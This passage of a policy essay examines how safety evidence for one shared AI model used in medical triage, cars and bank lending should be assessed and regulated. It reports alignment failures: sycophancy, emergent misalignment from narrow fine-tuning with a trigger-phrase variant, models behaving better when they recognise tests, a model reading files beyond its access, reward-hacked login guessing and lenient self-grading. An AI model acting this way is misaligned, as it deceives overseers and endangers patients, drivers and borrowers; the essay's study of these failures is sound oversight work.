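The bank moves to version 2 in the second month. The device manufacturer stays on version 1 and pays for continued access while the FDA reviews its submission. The carmaker rejects version 2 because it is too slow, then adopts the faster version 3 in the sixth month. All three products still contain "Model M", but each uses a different version.

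The shared part of the safety case now describes only the triage assistant's model. The authorities can confirm that they all hold the same evidence file, but two of them would be reading about a model that the companies they regulate no longer use. If a red team finds a new attack on version 2, the device manufacturer and the carmaker can't tell from that result whether their products are affected. The developer should test the attack on all three versions and list the other two as "untested" rather than "unaffected" until it has done so. Using different versions doesn't make the products independent, because the versions may share flaws.

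The developer can keep the shared part accurate by limiting each issue of it to one model version in one configuration. The developer must publish a new issue before any product uses new weights, and must reissue the existing one whenever another change or a newly discovered fault makes a claim false or alters its conditions of use. It must keep every old issue up to date until no product uses that version.

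Under this rule, the developer would have three issues to maintain by the sixth month. In the issue for version 2, it could not repeat the 2% claim about unwarranted agreement. It might instead claim a rate of at most 4%, which that version's 84 failures in 3,000 conversations would support, and each product maker would then have to decide whether 4% is low enough. In the issue for version 3, the developer could not claim any rate until someone had run the conversations again.

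## Alignment failures that appear in all three sectors

The three versions of Model M come from one developer, which probably used similar data and rewards to train them, so a flaw can persist from one version to the next. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that an outside partner had caught Claude Fable 5.1, during a test, reading files it should not have been able to access. The partner then searched its older records and found that Claude Fable 5 had done the same.

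An alignment failure occurs when a model, because of its training, pursues or produces something that its developer, the product maker or the user did not intend. The dropped "not" is probably an ordinary mistake, since nobody rewarded it. Flattery is an alignment failure because the people who rate a model's answers may reward it without meaning to.

### Sycophancy

A well-known example of sycophancy is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and rolled back within days. The updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The model had done well in standard tests and in a trial with some users. A few expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to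 decide on the release measured sycophancy. A safety evidence file compiled that week would have contained good scores and no mention of the sycophancy.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy with three tests: how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it repeats the user's opinions on subjects such as politics, and how far it goes to protect the user's self-image. The objection test matters most for the triage assistant. Model M might tell a patient to go to hospital, then back down when the patient insists that it's only heartburn. The developer's 3,000 conversations do not cover this because each user makes a false statement only once.

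Models can change their answers under very little pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models changed 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes. The paper also cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making a statement. The device manufacturer should therefore test both "could this be heartburn?" and "this is just heartburn".

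*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies with the same 60 opening messages and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. The average model was about as sycophantic as the one in the paper's main experiment. That model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user already wanted to do.

Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more inclined to discourage or lecture users. In a triage assistant, that tendency could lead to more unnecessary hospital visits. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when its standing instructions called for it and the harm seemed low. Product makers write those instructions, so a phrase such as "support the officer's judgement"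 can affect one version of a model more than another.

The three sectors' tests would catch this failure to different degrees. The device manufacturer's planned conversations, in which patients play down their symptoms and keep asking for reassurance, should reveal it. The manufacturer's 4,750 emergency cases would miss it if each case were a single message.

The carmaker's driving software would block an unsafe lane change, whoever suggested it. But track tests would not detect Model M assuring an exhausted driver that it is fine to drive for another two hours.

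The bank's main accuracy test would miss sycophancy because its 2,000 closed loan files contain no live remarks from an officer for Model M to agree with. The validators could add a remark to 500 of the files, saying "looks like a refusal to me" in one run and "looks fine to me" in another, and count how often the recommendation changes.

A sycophantic model doesn't necessarily lead people to worse decisions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 1,500 people each made ten economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away. After chatting with the model, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the model to push people further apart. Instructing the model to be more sycophantic weakened the effect, but still didn't leave people further apart than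 those who had no chat.

This is fairly good news for the bank, since two officers with opposite first impressions of a file might end up closer to agreement. It is less reassuring for the triage assistant, because the result is an average and the manufacturer's limit concerns one emergency patient in a thousand. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people discount flattery they are used to. The effect was smaller among people who used AI less than weekly, and someone with chest pain may be using the assistant for the first time.

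### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, for example recommending something dangerous or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

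*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which the broad misalignment largely disappeared when researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and the model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind it. In another variant, the model misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, so a test without that phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

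Later work has reproduced the effect in other models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including methods that adjust only a tiny part of the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varied from question to question, and they could partly predict this variation from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning.

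*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a replication close to banking, in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. A bank would presumably use mostly sound data, so these rates are not forecasts for one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also cites evidence that measured rates shift substantially when different judges or thresholds score the same answers. The usual measures also do not distinguish a misaligned model from one that has merely become less capable.

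None of the three product makers would fine-tune Model M on deliberately harmful data, but each might do so by accident:

- The device manufacturer uses old transcripts from an advice line that told people to wait because appointments were expensive.
- The carmaker uses recordings in which an earlier assistant obeyed drivers who wanted to speed.
- The bank uses files from a branch that pushed loans on people who couldn't repay them.

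Each company would then test its intended task. The device manufacturer's emergency cases would probably reveal that the assistant now delays care, but they wouldn't show that it also tells patients to stop taking their medicines. The bank would compare drafts with loan documents and find the facts correct. Its validators would probably ask the credit assistant only about loans, although an officer with a text box might ask it how to answer a customer's complaint. The carmaker has less to worry about because Model M can only choose commands from a fixed list.

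A product maker can check for broad damage by asking the model a few hundred general questions before and after fine-tuning. It should also test a third copy, fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses matched controls of this kind. If both fine-tuned copies get worse, fine-tuning itself may be the cause. If only the copy trained on the product's data gets worse, validators should examine that data, such as a bank's loan files.

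The most promising remedies require access to the model's internals. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity that carry the broad misalignment. Blocking these patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0%, but editing the model's weights afterwards did not remove the tendency. In the experiment with financial data, researchers tried two methods of adjusting the fine-tuned model's internal activity as it answered, which reduced the rate from 40.7% to only 24.2% and 20.8%.

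A bank that reaches Model M through a programming interface can't use any of these methods, so the developer would have to build them into its fine-tuning service. The bank can clean its data, but a few bad examples may still do harm even if they are thinly spread. In the persona experiments, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the broad misalignment worse.

Developers can make a similar mistake in their own training. Anthropic found that some exercises in which Claude operates a computer had accidentally rewarded guessing login details. The behavior spread to exercises without this flaw, and in a later test all the company's released models tried guessing every time they encountered a login screen. Anthropic removed the affected exercises from future training. Guessing login details is much milder than emergent misalignment, but a fault in the developer's training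 reaches every customer, not just the bank that fine-tuned the model.

### Models that recognise a test

Advanced models often recognise that they are being tested, and some then behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage. At a high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In one task, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo concluded that low rates like this did not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra recognised so many tests and Apollo had only three days for testing.

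Models sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Anthropic looks for this by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, recognising a test appeared to influence something the model chose to do, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how those choices changed, so readers can't correct the test results.

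*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that it could cheat on. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. Someone who saw only the second result would have underestimated the cheating on that task about fivefold. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The author did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative and chose this change to the prompt because it was the most revealing.

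A model that recognizes that it is being tested can also look worse than it is. OpenAI points out that a model may be careless because it believes nothing real is at stake. The UK AI Security Institute saw Astra take malicious actions in simulated security exercises, but couldn't tell how much the model's suspicion that the exercises were simulated had influenced its behavior.

Suppose Model M recognised 40% of the developer's 3,000 conversations about false statements as tests, and never agreed wrongly in those. All 42 failures would then come from the other 1,800 conversations. The failure rate in those 1,800 would be 2.3%, compared with 1.4% overall, and would exceed the 2% maximum in the shared part of the safety case.

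The device manufacturer would have a similar problem. If 40% of its 4,750 emergency cases gave no evidence about real use, 2,850 would remain. Even if the model missed none of those, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.105%, just over the manufacturer's limit of one missed emergency in a thousand.

Recognition affects almost every item in the evidence file.

| Item in the evidence file | Possible effect if Model M recognises the test |
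|---|---|
| Negation test | The model may read more carefully than usual, so 0.7% could be too low |
| Unwarranted agreement | The model may resist the user more than usual, so 1.4% could be too low |
| Everyday prompts | Probably a small effect, because the prompts came from real use |
| Unclear requests | The model may ask more questions than usual, so 98% could be too high |
| Red-team attacks | A successful attack still proves the fault, but failed attacks prove less |
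| Medical-exam score | The score shows what the model can do in an obvious exam |
| List of known faults | The list may omit faults that appear only outside tests |
| Version, configuration and training records | None |

Model M's developer can reduce this problem by testing on real material. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 9.6% of them, far below the rates Apollo saw. After OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either Astra or its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had voiced this suspicion, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Model M's developer could also report each result with and without such tasks, although this would address only the suspicions that the model writes down.

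Product makers have material that the developer lacks. In a March 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger describe giving an automated auditor standing instructions, tools and code from real products. The share of comparisons in which its tests were mistaken for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly, so greater realism doesn't always uncover more misbehaviour. The bank could still send its standing instructions to the developer, or run the developer's conversations inside the credit assistant.

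Some of the sectors' own tests are already realistic. The device manufacturer plans to run the triage assistant on live messages alongside a nurse, and the bank uses real loan files. The carmaker may be in the best position because a short command such as "turn left here" contains few clues about whether the car is on a test track or a public road.

### Correlated errors and second models

Besides common-cause failures, McDermid and colleagues describe common-mode failures, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. Model M could produce either kind. If it ignored a new slang phrase for "not", all three products would start making the same mistake in the same week.

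Engineers also try to avoid a single point of failure, which is a part whose failure alone can cause a hazard. They often add a second part that works differently. A second language model, like the one the bank's validators can run on the same loan files, seems an obvious choice.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examines how often models make the same mistakes, using data on more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The correlation was substantially higher for accurate models and for models that shared a developer or a base architecture. The study is more than a year old, but its findings suggest that better models may have more errors in common.

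Suppose Model M and a second model both misread the same 50 loan files, and the validators check only files where the two models disagree. If the models give the same wrong reading on 60% of the 50 files, the validators would miss 30 of the errors. If each model instead chose at random among three wrong readings, the validators would miss about 17.

Developers often check one of their models with another. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to search Astra's reasoning for signs that it was tailoring its behavior to its graders, and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 in a similar way on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. An older model can also be too weak to check well. Anthropic had tried out its computer exercises on earlier models, which couldn't find some of the shortcuts that later models found.

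A related model can still be useful. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to review a draft of the alignment assessment for Mythos 5.1. The older model judged the draft accurate but pointed out gaps in its list of the audit's blind spots. The bank could likewise use a second model to suggest where people should look, without treating its approval as independent evidence.

For the products themselves, a check that doesn't use a language model is usually better. A short program can compare every number in a draft with the loan file. The carmaker's driving software and the triage assistant's fixed questions already work without a language model.

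The three sectors' own tests would not show all three products failing together. Whether another body should look for such failures is a separate question.

### One shared assessment or three separate ones

Reusing safety evidence makes any mistakes in it more serious, because they carry over into every safety case that cites it. All three filings contain the developer's list of known faults. If sycophancy isn't on the list, the device manufacturer, the carmaker and the bank may all leave it out of their hazard analyses.

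Retesting can repeat an error if it uses the same grader. Suppose the developer's AI grader misses a third of the cases in which Model M wrongly agrees with the user, because the replies sound polite. The true count in the 3,000 conversations would then be 63 (2.1%) instead of 42 (1.4%). The bank cites the original figure. The device manufacturer and the carmaker write new conversations, but if they use the same grader, their results will also be too low.

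A simple calculation shows the effect of sharing one assessment. Suppose Model M has a flaw that matters in all three products, and an assessment misses this kind of flaw one time in ten. Three independent assessors could each examine the model for one product maker, or one assessor could examine it for all three. A product maker fixes the flaw only if its assessor finds it.

| Outcome | Three separate assessments | One shared assessment |
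|---|---|---|
| Flaw remains in no product | 72.9% | 90% |
| Flaw remains in one or two products | 27% | 0% |
| Flaw remains in all three | 0.1% | 10% |
| Average number of products with the flaw | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average is the same in both columns. The shared assessment is more likely to leave all three products free of the flaw, but it is also 100 times as likely to leave the flaw in all three. A single product maker has no reason to prefer either arrangement, since its risk is one in ten in both. The difference matters to people who could be affected by several failures at once.

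Separate assessments are much more valuable if the assessors share what they find. A flaw common to all three products then survives only if all three assessors miss it, which happens one time in a thousand. If they keep their findings confidential, more than a quarter of such flaws remain in at least one product, even though at least one assessor has almost certainly found them.

The one-in-a-thousand figure also depends on the assessors being independent. Suppose half of each assessor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, for example because they use the same AI grader. The chance that all three miss the flaw is then about 5%, or 50 times the original figure. Three assessors with the same tools may therefore catch fewer flaws than two who work differently and would both miss the flaw 1% of the time.

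Anthropic's experience supports using more than one kind of assessor. According to Anthropic, outside evaluators caught several recent cases of misbehaviour that its internal tests had missed, including one in which Fable 5.1 read files it was not supposed to access. A developer could keep most of the savings from a shared assessment by paying for a second one with different test questions, graders and staff, and sending both reports to every customer.

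### How much the products' own safeguards help

A product maker could object that most of these failures would never hurt anyone, because the products do narrow jobs and each has safeguards that the developer's tests leave out. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI had its models work in simulated offices, with and without a policy telling them when to ask for the user's approval. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate of misaligned outcomes was already much lower without the policy, which reduced it only from 3.4% to 3.0%. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately difficult, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. The policy is also a weak safeguard because it works only if the model follows it.

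For sycophancy, the objection is convincing in the car, at least for manoeuvres, because what the driver wants to hear doesn't affect the sensor readings. It is fairly convincing in the bank if the assistant finishes its draft before it sees the officer's opinion. The triage assistant's fixed questions help, but the patient supplies all the answers and nobody else reads the exchange. A patient who wants to be told it is heartburn may play down every symptom.

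Narrow use is a better defence against the effects of fine-tuning. A model that can only choose from a list of driving commands has little opportunity to give dangerous advice on other subjects. The credit assistant has more opportunity to do so because it writes free text. A loan officer would notice a draft that praised crime, but might not notice one that was slightly too relaxed about debt. The bank could avoid most of this risk by giving Model M better instructions and a library of lending rules instead of fine-tuning it.

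Safeguards outside the model work the same way whether or not the model recognises a test. But a product maker may have relied on test results to decide how strong to make those safeguards. The carmaker, for example, allows Model M at most one dangerous command in 10,000. If the model sends dangerous commands five times as often on the road as in testing, five times as many will get past the driving software.

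The objection is weakest for common-cause failures. The brake pedal, the loan officer and the fixed questions about danger signs are different enough that one flaw is unlikely to defeat them all. But if all three companies buy the developer's filter for hidden instructions, a single gap in it could expose all three products, while each company counts the filter as a separate layer of protection in its safety case.

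## Deciding who is responsible for failures that cross sectors

If Model M agrees too readily with patients, drivers and loan officers, the product makers can add safeguards, but only the developer can correct the model. A public body could take charge of such a flaw if it met four conditions:

1. Mandate: the law lets it act on a flaw that crosses sectors.
2. Information: it would hear of the flaw and could demand the evidence.
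3. Expertise: its staff could judge that evidence.
4. Power: it could make the developer change, restrict or withdraw the model.

Teichmann uses a similar list to divide duties among companies: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Under the first two, Model M's developer should be responsible for the flattery because it chose the training rewards and could have foreseen the result. It also has the information and expertise to fix the flaw. But if it has no legal duty to fix it, which is possible, a public body would have to make it act.

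### Which bodies meet the conditions

The table applies the test to sycophancy in all three products. The two national AI institutes, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the UK, are government bodies that test advanced models.

| Body | Mandate | Information | Expertise | Power over the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical regulator (FDA) | Medical devices | Manufacturers' filings and incident reports | Strong on devices, newer to language models | None; it can stop sales of the triage assistant |
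| Vehicle authority (NHTSA) | Vehicles and their equipment | Defect reports, and documents it demands in an investigation | Strong on vehicles | Limited; it can order a recall of the cars |
| Bank supervisor (such as the OCC) | Banks' soundness and compliance with the law | Banks' records, and those of some suppliers | Strong on traditional models | None; it can press the bank to stop using the assistant |
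| EU AI Office | General-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risks | Documents and model access on demand | Specialist, but few staff | Yes, including withdrawal from the EU market |
| US institute | Standards, research and voluntary testing | What developers agree to share | Strong | None |
| UK institute | Research and voluntary testing, mostly on security | What developers agree to share | Strong | None |
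| California, New York and Illinois | Catastrophic risks | Incident reports and published documents, plus audits in Illinois from 2028 | New to the work | Penalties, mainly for failing to publish or report |

Only the AI Office comes close to meeting all four conditions. The institutes probably know more about Model M than any sector regulator, but they can't order the developer to do anything. The sector regulators can give orders, but only about products in their own sectors. If the FDA took the triage assistant off the market, the bank could keep using the same model.

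Vehicle regulation already has a way to handle shared flaws within its own sector. When a supplier's part is defective in several companies' cars, the supplier and each carmaker must report it to NHTSA. Takata's faulty airbags led to recalls across many brands. NHTSA said in 2016 that it regards a car's software as vehicle equipment, but it is unclear whether this includes a model that runs on the developer's servers. Either way, these reporting rules don't cover hospitals or banks.

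US bank supervisors have less obvious authority over the developer. A 1962 law lets them examine companies that perform certain services for banks, and drafting credit decisions might qualify. They could then ask the developer about loan files, but would have no reason to ask about medical cases such as chest pain.

### What the EU's rules cover

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU regulates AI in two ways. It classes a system as "high-risk" because of its use, such as assessing borrowers, and a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" because of what it can do, whatever the use. The EU presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can designate other models, and one factor it considers is whether at least 10,000 registered businesses use the model.

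Developers of the most advanced models must address risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and have a model withdrawn, according to Gao Ya (2026) in Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

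Sycophancy in all three products fits part of the Act's definition of systemic risk rather well, because the definition includes harm to public health that can spread widely through the supply chain. The EU's voluntary code of practice also lists misalignment with human intent and unreliable performance as possible sources of systemic risk. But the Act's definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the developer could point out that much weaker models flatter people too. The developer has no clear obligation to treat a 2.8% rate of unwarranted agreement as a systemic risk, although the AI Office could probably investigate if the flaw harmed many patients.

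The duty to report incidents has a lower threshold. A developer of a systemic-risk model must report any serious incident, which can be a single death. Under the code, the developer must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to someone's health within 15 days. However, the AI Office would receive such a report about Model M only after someone had been hurt.

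The AI Office may also lack the staff to pursue an ordinary flaw. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Still, the Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Even a body with strong powers needs someone to tell it about a problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on general-purpose models. The bank could use the channel for companies if the developer's documents did not meet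 the Act's requirements. National authorities may be slower to respond, because by March only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact.

### What the US state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the most advanced AI models. New York's resembles California's because of a late compromise. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's.

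| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits a year later |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
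| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Must the state pass reports to other authorities? | No, but it may | No, but it may | No, but it may |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws concern "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's database copy of the law, defines this as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

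Suppose sycophancy leads the triage assistant to reassure 80 people with heart attacks over a year, and 60 of them die. That is more than 50 deaths, but each would probably count as a separate incident. Reassuring a patient also isn't one of the three kinds of conduct the definition covers. The bank's wrongful refusals and the carmaker's overtired drivers would fall outside it for the same reasons.

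A developer must report any "critical safety incident", and a few kinds qualify without harming 50 people. Loss of control of a model counts if it injures one person, but a model that flatters a patient is still under its developer's control in the ordinary sense. Another kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test might come close to this, but the deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

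The laws may not apply to Model M. They cover only models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so the state may change it.

Illinois goes furthest, requiring annual audits of large developers from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see unredacted documents, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. But the auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements on catastrophic risk and disclosure, so a developer could pass even if its model still flattered patients.

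New York has one advantage in the bank's case because its new office is part of the department that supervises state-chartered banks and can make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. Staff who learn of a dangerous model could easily ask which banks use it. But they would first need a report, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* doesn't require one for sycophancy.

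### One flaw, found first by the bank

Suppose it is spring 2027, all three products are on sale in the United States, and every version of Model M has the flaw.

On Monday 1 March, the bank's validators run 500 closed loan files through the model twice, with an officer's remarks reversed the second time. The model's recommendation changes in 60 files, or 12%. The bank stops showing officers' remarks to the model.

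The bank doesn't have to tell its supervisor that the model agrees too readily. US banks must report certain computer-security incidents within 36 hours, but only those that seriously disrupt their operations or threaten to, and this flaw does neither. If the flaw led the bank to send applicants letters with the wrong reasons for refusal, it may have to correct the letters, but it still wouldn't have to tell its supervisor.

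On 8 March the bank reports the fault to the developer, as its contract requires. On 15 March the developer confirms that versions 1, 2 and 3 all behave this way. This isn't a critical safety incident, so the state deadlines for reporting one don't apply. If it were, the developer would have to tell New York and Illinois by 18 March and California, which allows 15 days, by 30 March. No general US rule requires the developer to warn its other customers.

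A developer that doesn't warn its customers could still have to pay for it. Kierans and colleagues argue that US courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if the whole industry does less. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. Emailing every customer would cost even less. However, a lawsuit usually comes after the harm.

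The developer's contract with the device manufacturer requires it to disclose known faults, so it notifies the manufacturer on 22 March. The manufacturer tests the triage assistant and finds on 5 April that the assistant withdraws its advice to go to hospital when patients insist that they have heartburn. A manufacturer must report a malfunction to the FDA within 30 days if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury, so this report is due by 5 May. If the manufacturer concludes on 5 April that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, it has five working days to report, until 12 April.

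The FDA publishes many of these reports in a searchable database, so the carmaker could in theory find this one. But the report would name the triage assistant and might not mention Model M. The FDA also has no general duty to alert NHTSA.

The carmaker's contract has no terms about faults, so the carmaker may first hear of the flaw in June, when a driver complains that the assistant encouraged a tired relative to keep driving. If the carmaker decides its cars have a safety defect, it has five working days to tell NHTSA. NHTSA's separate incident-reporting order would help only after a crash.

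The device manufacturer therefore learns of the flaw within three weeks of the bank's discovery, but only because of its contract, and the carmaker may never learn of it. The result would be better if the manufacturer or the carmaker had found the flaw first, because a medical report or a vehicle recall would leave a public record. The bank is the only one of the three with no duty to report such a flaw to anyone outside its contracts.

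In the EU, the bank's position should change in December 2027, when providers of high-risk systems will have to investigate at once and tell the responsible authority if they learn that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For the credit assistant, that authority would normally be the financial supervisor, which could then contact the AI Office. The AI Office could question the developer. The developer also has to keep its documents for product makers up to date, so the carmaker might eventually read about the flaw in them, though the Act sets no deadline for telling the carmaker.

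### Proposals for cross-sector oversight

McDermid and colleagues propose keeping the sector regulators and adding national AI regulators beside them. The national regulators would advise sector regulators on general-purpose models and receive their warnings about problems that go beyond one sector. They would also watch for failures across sectors, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing at once. However, a sector regulator can pass on only what it knows, and in the example the bank's supervisor knows nothing about the problem. A national regulator would therefore need reports directly from developers and product makers, at a much lower threshold than the state laws set. With that addition, the proposal suits Model M well. The US and UK institutes could start advising sector regulators now, because advice requires no new powers.

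A more ambitious idea is for a regulator to approve the model itself before sale. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew on the FDA's methods to propose that developers of foundation models should have to prove to a regulator that their models are safe. But the FDA judges a product against its intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA preferred to assess the finished device. A review lasting several months could also take up much of a model's commercial life. Supporters could reply that a regulator could check before release that the developer has tested the model for known alignment failures and told its customers the results, without declaring it safe for every use. That would be useful, though a much weaker check than drug approval.

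The existing regulators could instead choose one of themselves to lead, or keep a joint file on each widely used model. EU financial law already assigns one of three European authorities to lead the oversight of each critical technology supplier, but all three oversee finance. If NHTSA led for Model M, it might focus on response times and overlook flattery, and a bank supervisor might care most about outages. Limiting the lead regulator to maintaining the file and alerting the others whenever a shared claim failed would reduce this problem, since each regulator would still decide about its own products. The developer would have to consent to regulators sharing its trade secrets.

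Brundage and colleagues favour independent private auditors with deep access to developers. The audits would cover unintended behaviour, including errors caused by a model pursuing the wrong goal or performing unreliably, as well as wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Sycophancy would clearly be within scope, unlike in the Illinois audits. But an auditor can't force a developer to change a model, and a developer that pays the fee may look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. These measures address leniency better than they address the auditor's inability to force changes. For the second problem, Brundage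 and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of government purchasing, especially in health and defence. This might influence a developer that sells to public hospitals, but would do little for the carmaker.

Others think the sector regulators are enough. The British government took roughly this view in 2023, when it asked existing regulators to apply common AI principles within their own fields. Supporters argue that Model M hurts nobody until someone uses it, and that the people who understand chest pain or overtaking work for the sector regulators. McDermid and colleagues accept part of this, since traditional safety engineers don't think anyone can assess a risk without knowing the use. Kierans and colleagues object that some dangers arise during development, for example if a model learns to deceive its developer or someone steals it. No sector regulator would be watching at that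 stage. For sycophancy, though, the case for sector regulators is strong. The carmaker could have made the assistant tell tired drivers to stop, and NHTSA could have ordered a recall, if either had known about the flaw in March.

That makes notification the most urgent gap, and a law could close it without creating a regulator or requiring approval of any model. The law would require a developer that confirms a fault in a general-purpose model to warn every customer and one national body. Because a large model has hundreds of faults, and customers would soon stop reading notices about all of them, the law could cover only faults that disprove a claim in the shared part of the safety case or could foreseeably cause serious harm in a customer's known use. Under a five-day deadline, the carmaker would have learned of the fault by 20 March.
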